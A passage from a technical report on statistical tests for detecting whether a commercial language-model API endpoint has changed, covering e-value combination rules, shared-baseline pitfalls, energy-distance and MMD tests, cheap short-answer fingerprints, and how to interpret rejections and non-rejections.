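Leshin and colleagues do not report the alarm threshold, the number of relabellings, how they convert p-values to e-values or how they combine the e-values. With the conversion 1/(2√p) and a threshold of 20, multiplying the e-values would reach the threshold after 18 unremarkable p-values of about 0.18, whereas averaging them would require p-values around 0.0006 or lower. The temperature change could therefore have been barely visible in each of the 18 fingerprints or obvious in most of them, depending on the combination rule.

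The results also don't establish a long-run false alarm rate. The controlled experiments include too few fingerprints before each change to estimate it well. Moonshot's record, which has no alarms in November, is more informative. But because there were no alarms, the system never replaced the baseline, and that month's comparisons all shared it. They therefore provide much less information about false alarms than the same number of independent tests.

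### Why a shared baseline makes multiplication unsafe

If the baseline is unusual, every later fingerprint will look different from it. Suppose an unchanged endpoint returns "yes" to a question half the time, and each sample contains 1,000 responses. The number of "yes" responses has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 16. By chance, the baseline contains 532, two standard deviations above the mean.

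A typical new sample, with 500 "yes" responses, then gives a p-value of about 0.16. More than 20% of later tests reject at the 5% level, causing about 50 false alarms a month instead of 12. The product of the e-values typically grows by a factor of 1.4 per test, so it reaches 20 after about nine tests, or a little more than a day.

Each p-value is still valid on its own, because the test rejects at most 5% of the time across all the baselines the tester could have drawn. The e-values also average at most 1 across those baselines. But a series of low p-values suggests that this baseline is unusual, so the next p-value will probably be low too. Given the earlier results, the next e-value can average more than 1, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

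In this example, about 15% of baselines are far enough from the true rate for the product to grow indefinitely. A tester who monitors for long enough will therefore get a false alarm on at least 15% of unchanged endpoints, rather than the nominal 5%. Stability Monitor has this problem if it multiplies e-values as though each were valid given the past, but not if it averages them.

### Rules that remain valid when the tester stops at an alarm

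The average of several e-values is an e-value, no matter how they depend on each other, because averaging can't raise the expected value above 1. According to *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020), no other symmetric rule for arbitrarily dependent e-values is essentially better. The average is guaranteed to be an e-value when the number of tests is fixed, but a tester who updates it after every test and stops when it reaches 20 needs a stronger guarantee.

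Suppose the first e-value is 20 with probability 5% and otherwise 0. The second is 40 with probability 2.5%, but only when the first was 0, and is otherwise 0. Both have an expected value of 1, yet the running average reaches 20 by the second test with probability 7.5%. A third e-value of 60 with probability 1.7% could raise that probability further.

This pattern cannot occur with a shared baseline. If the endpoint is unchanged and the tester always collects samples in the same way, each new sample is drawn independently and compared with the same baseline, so the e-values are exchangeable. The chance that their running average *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 5%, a result Ramdas and Wang call the exchangeable Markov inequality. The tester can therefore keep one baseline, average the e-values and stop at the first alarm.

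Averaging the e-values slows detection. The running average can reach 20 only if some e-values are at least 20. The conversion 1/(2√p) with 999 relabellings limits e-values to 15.8, so no change would ever trigger an alarm. Even with 9,999 relabellings and the lowest possible p-value at every test after a change, an average that includes 100 tests from before the change needs 64 more tests to reach 20, which takes eight days at eight tests a day. Multiplying the e-values took nine tests, even with larger p-values.

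If the e-values might depend on each other in some other way, the tester can fix weights in advance that add up to 1 and keep a running sum of weight times e-value. Ramdas and Wang prove that this sum remains valid at any stopping time, whatever the dependence, even if each test reanalyzes the entire history. But with equal weights over 240 tests, one e-value would have to reach 4,800 to trigger an alarm on its own. With the same conversion, this requires a p-value of about one in 100 million, so the Bonferroni correction is better for detecting a sudden change.

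Multiplication is safe if the tester compares each new sample with a fresh baseline, because the p-values are then independent when the endpoint is unchanged. The baselines must all come from the old version. If the tester instead compares sample 1 with sample 2 and sample 3 with sample 4, neither comparison can detect a change that happens between samples 2 and 3. Collecting separate baselines in advance for 240 tests would take 192,000 requests of the kind Stability Monitor uses. Fresh baselines are more practical when the old version is still available.

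Another option is to compare each new sample with all the earlier ones together, shuffling old and new responses to the same prompt. The p-value does not depend on the order in which the earlier samples arrived. If the endpoint is unchanged, every order was equally likely, so the p-values are independent apart from ties, which only make the test more conservative. The tester can then convert the p-values to e-values and multiply them.

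Comparing each new sample with all earlier responses uses all the data and needs no extra requests, but if a change goes undetected, responses from the changed endpoint accumulate in the history. Once they make up half of it, the difference in frequencies between the new sample and the history is half as large and the energy distance falls to a quarter of its original value, so the early tests after a change matter most.

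| Rule | Valid when the tester stops at the first alarm? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reject whenever p ≤ 0.05 | No | About 12 false alarms in 240 tests |
| Reject when p ≤ 0.05/240 | Yes, for 240 tests | Ignores weak evidence that persists |
| Multiply, one shared baseline | No | An unusual baseline causes a false alarm |
| Average, one shared baseline | Yes, if the samples are exchangeable | Slow after a long quiet period |
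| Add with weights fixed in advance | Yes, with any dependence | Needs extremely small p-values |
| Multiply, a fresh baseline each time | Yes | Many extra requests to the old version |
| Multiply, each sample against the whole history | Yes | The history absorbs changes |

### Resets and slow drift

These guarantees cover one series of tests. After an alarm and a reset, a new series begins with its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance over several years can be much higher.

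Stability Monitor's reset rule adds another problem, because it uses the fingerprint that triggered the alarm as the new baseline. After a false alarm, that fingerprint is likely to be unusual. In the "yes" example, suppose the first comparison gives a p-value of 0.000625, which is enough for an alarm on its own. The two samples are then about 4.8 standard deviations apart, and on average each is 2.4 from the true rate, in opposite directions. The system has replaced one bad baseline with another, which makes a second false alarm likely. Collecting a fresh baseline after each alarm avoids this but takes another 800 requests.

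Resetting the baseline can also hide slow drift, which a fixed baseline detects well because the distance from it keeps growing. Suppose an endpoint's "yes" rate falls by one percentage point a week, from 70% to 50% over 20 weeks. Compared with the original baseline, the energy distance at the end is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. But if hardware changes or false alarms cause a reset every two weeks, the drift between resets never exceeds two points, and its energy distance never exceeds 0.0008. Someone reading the log would see a series of separate changes, each followed by a stable period, and could not tell that the "yes" rate had fallen 20 points in total.

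Keeping the original baseline solves this. The tester can compare the newest sample with it once a month, for example, to measure the total change, and reserve part of the 5% for these extra tests. Comparisons with the current baseline still detect new changes.

### Testing against a baseline model that still runs

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid the shared baseline by querying both versions throughout. Each new prompt goes to the baseline model and the current one, and a scoring function rates both responses from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier scores how the models differ and bets on the next pair. If the scores are b for the baseline model and b′ for the current one, the winnings are multiplied by

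$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

With ε = 0, this averages 1 if the models have the same distribution of scores, because φ(b) and φ(b′) then have the same average. The network trains only on earlier pairs, so each bet is valid given the past. The test rejects when the winnings reach 20. A positive ε lets the tester tolerate changes up to a chosen distance between the two score distributions. Both models receive the same prompts, so the prompts can change over time without causing false alarms.

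Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning and saved ten checkpoints of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts. When they compared the original models with themselves, false positive rates stayed below 5%.

They also ran an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples, after every batch of 25. In 24 runs per model, it gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs (two of 24) for two of the three models and none for the third. The betting test gave false alarms in 4.2% of runs for one model and none for the others. This experiment is too small to demonstrate the problem of repeated testing, since a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would give at least two false alarms in 24 runs about a third of the time. The mathematical argument against repeated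 uncorrected testing is much stronger.

The tolerance ε is useful when some change is expected. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to the distance that changing the sampling settings, including temperature, had produced in Llama 3. They could then test whether fine-tuning had altered toxicity by more than that. But ε is hard to choose because their estimates of the distance kept rising as they added training data.

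This audit needs continued access to the baseline model, which customers of a commercial endpoint often lose. It also detects changes only in the behavior that the scoring function measures. It would miss a formatting change that didn't affect toxicity, for example, but an energy-distance test on the text might detect it.

### Tracking log probabilities

Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than a single sampled token. Chauvin and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for one token, and average each token's log probability over several requests. Their statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new values.

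They tested it on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. On average, the statistic was higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' test on sampled text. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, instead of $146. The main limitation is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

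Because the method is cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly checks. Testing each check at the 5% level would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms if no endpoint had changed. They instead compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them, and reported a change only when the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

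This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the published weights to guarantee stability. Fireworks had the highest rate, with nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, while OpenAI had none in 6.9. At least one suspected change seems superficial, as the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the tokenizer changed. Two others appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same model, so the 37 are not all separate events.

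No provider confirmed any of the changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The 12-standard-deviation rule makes false alarms from ordinary noise unlikely, but its false alarm rate is unknown because consecutive windows share most of their responses and the statistic may not follow a normal distribution.

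The moving baseline also makes this method poor at detecting slow drift. If a change spreads evenly over ten days, two neighboring 24-hour windows differ by only about a tenth of the total change, and the drift raises the recent average that the rule uses for comparison. If a sudden change falls just short of the threshold, the method can no longer detect it once both windows lie after it.

B3IT's live monitoring used a fixed baseline instead. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted a change only if the distance from the baseline stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four more. Requiring low distances first protects against an unusual baseline, which would make the distance high from the start. Requiring the change to persist filters out isolated false alarms, but it delays confirmation by several days and misses brief faults.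 The rule flagged eight endpoints, one of which has clear outside confirmation. Together AI's public changelog shows that on January 29 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

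## What the test detects and what a rejection means

Most published measurements of power come from tests related, some of them very closely, to the energy distance on embeddings.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues published the most detailed measurements. Their statistic is an MMD whose kernel k counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. If L is the maximum length, the number of positions that differ is L − k. Using that number as the distance gives

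$$D^2 = 2E[L-k(X,Y)] - E[L-k(X,X')] - E[L-k(Y,Y')] = \mathrm{MMD}^2,$$

because the L terms cancel. For each prompt, their statistic is therefore an energy distance between token sequences instead of embeddings.

The median power of 77.4%, with about ten responses to each of 25 Wikipedia prompts, hides large differences between models. These are the rejection rates at the 5% level when the reference was the full-precision model:

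| Model | Watermarked | 4-bit precision | 8-bit precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% |

The test would reject an unchanged model about 5% of the time, and it rejected the 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B hardly more often. A tester can't predict this from the type of change alone, since the test easily detected the same 8-bit method in the 70B models.

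The test also had low power against half precision (16 bits instead of 32), and its power rose only slowly with more responses. Other statistics, such as one that checks whether two responses match exactly, reached full power against this change with enough data. Gao and colleagues conclude that the two precisions differ in ways their kernel doesn't capture. The change may affect which tokens occur together, while the kernel responds only to how often each token occurs at each position.

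The test easily detected larger changes. It detected a change in temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 in 97 to 100% of cases. It detected fine-tuning of Llama-3 8B more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages.

Many APIs return text without token boundaries, so Gao and colleagues also ran the test on characters. Power against the 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B fell from 79% to 30%, and against the 4-bit version from 93% to 38%. With 50 responses per prompt instead of ten, power rose to 96% and 100%, respectively. The character-level test always detected the replacement of one model with another, except within the Llama family, where power ranged from 53% to 100%.

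In summer 2024, they applied the character version to 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, all serving one of four Llama models. Because many providers legitimately use half precision, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the half-precision weights. They repeated each test on ten samples at the 1% level and required at least half of the repetitions to reject. Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Perplexity, all four from Amazon, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

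### Small models, mixed traffic and serving software

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, used the same statistic with similar prompts and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. For smaller models, power to detect 8-bit versions stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Gao and colleagues also measured power of 8% for Llama-3.1 8B. But they measured 79% for Llama-3 8B, so the test can have high power for some small models.

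Cai and colleagues also simulated a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper version. The test normally detects 8-bit precision in the 70B Llama models, but its power dropped to about 5% when only 20% of the responses came from the 8-bit version.

The form of the statistic explains the steep fall. If a share s of the new responses comes from a different distribution A and the rest from the old distribution P, every difference in probability shrinks by a factor of s. The energy distance is quadratic in these differences, so

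$$D^2\big(P,\ (1-s)P+sA\big) = s^2\,D^2(P,A).$$

A provider that diverts a small part of its traffic to another model is much harder to catch than one that replaces the model completely. If it diverts 20% of its traffic (s = 0.2), the energy distance is only 4% of what it would be under complete replacement. The noise in a prompt's estimate shrinks in proportion to the number of responses, so the tester would need about 25 times as many responses per prompt to get the same power.

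Cai and colleagues also warn that different serving software can make the same model look different, so that an honest provider fails the test. They cite Gao and colleagues for large MMD values at Together AI, but that audit passed every Together endpoint. The experiments by Cai and colleagues support the warning better. For two models, tested on 100 prompts at temperature 0, responses from several API services never exactly matched those of a local copy. Log probabilities also varied between serving programs and between GPU types. Exact matching is a much stricter standard than a two-sample test, so these results show that differences exist but not how often they cause a rejection. The problem mainly affects testers whose reference sample comes from a local copy. When a tester compares an endpoint with its own past outputs, a switch of serving software is one of the changes the test is meant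 to find.

In another experiment, they trained classifiers, including one based on embeddings, to tell the responses of a quantized model (one run at lower precision) from those of the original. Accuracy ranged from 48.7 to 51.7%, no better than guessing. But each classification used only one response, while a two-sample test can combine hundreds of responses to the same prompts. Stability Monitor, which uses embeddings, detected a switch to 8-bit precision with the first fingerprint it took afterward.

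### Cheaper tests that use very short answers

Much of the cost of a text-based test comes from generating text, so two newer methods use answers of one or a few words.

B3IT looks for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost tied. If their scores inside the model differ by δ and the temperature is τ, the probability of the higher-scoring token, ignoring all others, is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/\tau}}.$$

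Suppose a small update changes δ from 0 to 0.01. At temperature 1, this raises the probability from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At temperature 0.001, it raises the probability from 50% to 99.995%, so a few responses are enough to reveal the change.

Chauvin and colleagues measured the difference in answer frequencies by the total variation distance, averaged over prompts. They compared B3IT with Gao and colleagues' MMD test on slightly altered versions of nine open models. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, B3IT's statistic was higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one 90% of the time. The figure for the MMD test was 61% at that price and 88% at $67 a year. B3IT's figure was still 87% when the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning.

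This sensitivity has drawbacks. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the observed ties to rounding and to variation in how servers process requests, so a change in server load might also shift the answers. B3IT is also a poor measure of a change's size, since a trivial update can completely flip a tied answer. Finally, the researchers found a suitable prompt for only 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched.

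*Distributional fingerprint auditing* uses questions with a short list of permitted answers, such as picking a letter, a number or a color. Models have different favorites when asked to choose at random. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, collected 1,000 reference responses to each of five such questions. An audit then takes 50 new responses to each, or 250 requests, and compares the frequencies for each question with a chi-squared test. The five p-values go into the *Cauchy combination test*:

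$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\big[\pi(\tfrac12-p_j)\big], \qquad p = \frac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}.$$

A very small p-value becomes a huge term in the sum, so one clear difference is enough to reject. *Fisher's method* adds up the logarithms of the p-values instead and is better at combining weak evidence. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, use it to combine tests on several features of generated text. The table compares both methods with the Bonferroni correction, which here multiplies the smallest p-value by five:

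| Five p-values | Bonferroni | Cauchy | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.001 and four of 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| Five of 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.011 |

The summed energy distance is more like Fisher's method in this respect, because small differences on many prompts add up.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 substitutions in which one of 16 models is replaced by another. The average p-value was below 0.005 even for the substitution that was hardest to detect. For four of the claimed models, they also report that more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. That accuracy figure averages over 15 substitutes and only one honest endpoint, so it would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 8%. For the same four models, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

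Each of these substitutions replaced the whole model, a much larger change than switching to 8-bit precision. The chi-squared p-values are also approximations that can fail when some answers are rare. A tester could instead compute p-values by permuting outputs within each prompt, which takes very little extra computation.

Wang and colleagues compared models by their tool choices. With ten prompt templates and 25 choices per template (250 requests), they distinguished 98.9% of 630 pairs of different models. With 60 templates and five choices per template (300 requests), they distinguished only 68.6%. This fits the earlier calculation that extra responses per prompt increase power faster than extra prompts.

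None of these five studies directly compares its own statistic with the energy distance on embeddings. Wang and colleagues came closest by including an MMD test on embeddings in one experiment, but they did so with a different aim. The figures above show which changes are hard to detect and roughly how many responses a test needs, but not whether the energy distance on embeddings would do better or worse. A tester therefore has to measure the energy-distance test's power on the prompts in use.

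### What a rejection does and does not show

If only a change in the endpoint could have made the samples non-exchangeable, a rejection is evidence that the output distribution changed for at least one prompt. It does not identify the cause or show that the responses got worse.

Wang and colleagues showed that a test can easily reject when the weights have not changed. For five open models, they changed only the system prompt, using a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. Gao and colleagues' text-based test rejected in 10 of the 15 comparisons, including three of the five with the single space. The MMD test on embeddings rejected in three of the 15, and the test on tool choices rejected in one.

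Wang and colleagues call these rejections false positives because they want to know whether a provider has swapped the model. Someone who monitors an endpoint for any change would call most of them correct, since the system prompt is part of the endpoint and the responses did change. A customer therefore needs more evidence to accuse a provider of swapping models than to ask why the responses look different.

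Tool choices are not a pure measure of the weights either. Instructions for a typical agent framework made the tool-choice test reject for two of six unchanged models. It also failed to reject for a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, which the text-based test rejected. If the text has changed but the tool choices have not, the cause could be a hidden system prompt or lower numerical precision.

Miao and colleagues found similar effects with their short questions. When they kept the model but asked for a particular answer format or style, their test rejected DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. Under milder changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time.

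To find out whether a rejection means lower quality, the tester has to measure quality separately. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints or model versions with the difference in their accuracy on coding problems. They found a moderate relationship, with R² = 0.392, so the MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy difference. It doesn't indicate which version is better. Their results for Llama-3.1 8B on 20 coding problems show how loose the connection is:

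| Source | Test rejected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision weights | (reference) | 67% |
| Half-precision weights | (reference) | 39% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 68% |
| Amazon | 100% | 52% |
| Groq | 98% | 26% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 6% |
| Azure | 29% | 72% |

Fireworks and Perplexity both failed the test every time, but Fireworks was as accurate as the full-precision weights and Perplexity got almost everything wrong. The full-precision and half-precision weights also differed in accuracy by 28 percentage points, although half precision was the hardest change to detect on Wikipedia text. A small change in the output distribution on one set of prompts can accompany a large change in accuracy on another.

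Judged quality can also stay nearly the same when the text changes. In the September 2026 study, Kaplan found that a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored within 0.3 points of the original on a seven-point scale. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a text-based test distinguished a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B from the original. The two studies may have used different 4-bit methods, but they suggest that a change can be statistically clear yet too small for most readers to care about.

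No test on outputs can prove which weights produced them. Cai and colleagues discuss *trusted execution environments*, secure areas of a processor that can certify which software and weights are running. In their trial, using one reduced the server's throughput by less than 3% under heavy use. This approach requires suitable hardware and the provider's cooperation, which customers usually can't demand.

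### Following up a rejection

It's best to repeat the test soon after a rejection, before a temporary fault disappears. Reusing the whole reference sample makes the repeat less informative, because an unusual reference sample can cause both rejections. A tester can avoid this by setting aside half of the reference responses for the repeat, though this lowers the power of each test. If the two tests share no reference or new responses and each has a 5% threshold, both reject an unchanged endpoint only 0.25% of the time. If the repeat does not reject, the first result may have been a false alarm, the fault may have been brief, or the repeat may have missed it.

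The next step is to see which prompts are responsible. The total is the sum of the prompts' energy distances, so sorting the prompts by energy distance shows which contributed most. With 25 prompts, some will have large values by chance. To claim that a particular prompt has changed, the tester should calculate a permutation p-value for each prompt and correct for the number of prompts. The Bonferroni threshold for 25 prompts is 0.05/25 = 0.002, which requires at least 499 relabellings.

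That threshold is hard to meet. In the earlier example where all ten reference responses were "Paris", five "Lyon" responses among the ten new ones were enough to reject when that prompt was tested alone. With the correction, it takes eight. A small change spread over many prompts can therefore produce a tiny overall p-value even though no single prompt meets the threshold. The overall rejection still stands, but the tester can't say which prompts changed.

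The tester can gain power by using the first test to choose a few suspicious prompts and the repeat test to confirm them. With five prompts to check, the threshold is 0.01 instead of 0.002. The estimate of the size of the change should also come from the repeat test, to avoid selection bias.

A tester can rarely tell what happened from the numbers alone, so someone has to read the responses. Mixing the old and new responses to a prompt and hiding the labels helps, since a reader who knows which are new will tend to find a difference. Simple measurements can also reveal a pattern, and length, language, refusals and formatting are good ones to start with. Dima and colleagues use features such as sentiment and range of vocabulary. A tester who tries many features has to correct for multiple comparisons or confirm the pattern in fresh responses.

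Token counts can reveal a hidden system prompt. Many APIs report how many input tokens they processed, and for open models the tester can calculate the expected number. Wang and colleagues did this for 75 endpoints and found that 44% deviated from the model's official template. One Llama endpoint consistently processed 25 extra tokens. In a separate comparison of nine endpoints with local copies, the text-based test rejected all five endpoints that had extra tokens. It also rejected three of the four without them, so hidden prompts were probably not the only cause.

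Responses from candidate models can help a tester identify a suspected replacement. Miao and colleagues calculate how likely the observed answers would be under each candidate and choose the best match. In simulations where the replacement answered every request, this method identified the right model 98% of the time from five responses to each of the five questions. It can also estimate what share of requests went to the replacement. With 50 responses per question and an even split between two models, the typical error was about six percentage points. Both results assume that the true replacement is among the candidates and that the provider has not altered the settings.

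### How large the change is

A p-value does not measure the size of a change, because it also depends on the number of responses. If the endpoint that answers "yes" 70% of the time drops to 68%, a comparison of 10,000 responses from each date will typically give a p-value of about 0.002. If it drops to 40% instead, ten responses from each date might contain seven and four "yes" answers, which gives a p-value of 0.37.

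The unbiased version of the energy distance is a better measure of the size of a change. For yes-or-no answers, it is easy to convert to a change in the "yes" rate. For example, a value of 0.08 means a change of 20 percentage points.

For embeddings, the energy-distance estimate means little without null runs that use the same prompts, sample sizes and gap in time. These runs show how far the estimate normally is from zero. If they usually give totals between −0.3 and 0.3, a total of 0.4 is barely outside the normal range, while a total of 6 is clearly a large change.

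A measured distance is easier to interpret when compared with the distances that known changes produce. Gao and colleagues found an MMD of 0.03 between Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B and the published weights, about the same as between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. A tester can get similar reference points by running the prompts at another temperature, on an older version and on a cheaper model.

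The formula for mixed traffic can also express the size of a change as a share of requests sent to another model. If the distance between outputs on two dates is 4% of the distance to a cheaper model's outputs, the change is as large as if the provider had sent 20% of requests to that model, since 0.2² = 0.04. Many other changes could produce the same distance, so the 20% describes only the size of the change.

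### What a non-rejection allows

When the test does not reject, the endpoint may be unchanged or the test may have missed a change. Interpreting the result further requires knowing which changes the test would probably have detected. With 100 "yes" or "no" answers per date and an initial "yes" rate of 70%, the rate has to fall by about 19 percentage points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. With 1,000 answers per date, a fall of about six points is enough. For the smaller sample, a useful report would therefore say that the test did not reject and that it had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 19 points.

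For free text, the tester can use simulation to estimate how large a change must be for the test to detect it. One way is to take two random samples from a large collection of stored responses, replace a share of one sample with another model's responses, and run the full test. Repeating this many times with different shares shows what share must be replaced for the test to reject 80% of the time. The answer applies only to that kind of change, so it's worth simulating several, such as lower precision, a new system prompt and a smaller model.

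Gao and colleagues' audit shows why this matters. They ran the same procedure on models they had altered themselves. It detected 4-bit precision every time for all four Llama models, so an endpoint that passed was very unlikely to be using the same 4-bit method. It detected 8-bit precision in 92 to 100% of cases for the two 70B models, but in only 12% for Llama-3.1 8B and never for Llama-3 8B. A pass for either of the smaller models therefore says almost nothing about 8-bit precision. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all four of its endpoints passed. (Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

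To claim that nothing important has changed, the tester needs an *equivalence test*. The tester decides in advance on a margin, the smallest change that would matter, and must then reject the null hypothesis that the change is at least that large. For a difference in averages or rates, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

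Suppose the "yes" rate was 70% in the reference sample and 69% in the new one, and the tester has set a margin of five percentage points:

| Responses in each sample | 90% interval for the change | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −11.7 to +9.7 points | No evidence of a change, but equivalence not shown |
| 1,000 | −4.4 to +2.4 points | Equivalent within five points |

An ordinary test would not reject in either case, but only the larger sample supports the claim that the rate is practically unchanged.

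Kaplan applied this method to judged quality, with a margin of 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. Four of the seven conditions were equivalent to the original model: the 4-bit version, the two null comparisons and a relaxed form of speculative decoding. A 3-bit version lost 0.5 points on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese and 1.1 on multi-step math problems, so testing only on English prose would have underestimated the loss on the other material.

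An equivalence test on the energy distance is harder because a margin has no obvious meaning for embeddings, and the usual confidence intervals work poorly when the true distance is close to zero. The simulation with replaced responses can be used instead. The tester chooses the smallest replacement that would matter, such as 20% of responses coming from a cheaper model, and simulates the total many times. If the observed total is lower than 95% of the simulated ones, the data are evidence against a change of that kind and size. Other changes with the same energy distance may produce more variable totals, so the conclusion may not hold for them.

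Quality scores and yes-or-no rates are easier to justify to someone who has to act on the result, but equivalence on one score doesn't establish equivalence on others.

Even a precise result applies only to the prompts in the set. Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could recognize those prompts and send only them to the genuine model. Prompts repeated word for word every few hours are easy to recognize.

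Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some prompts private and replacing them regularly. This works if the tester can send each new prompt to a trusted copy of the model. Without one, the tester has to choose the private prompts and collect their reference responses in advance, then hold them back until they are needed.
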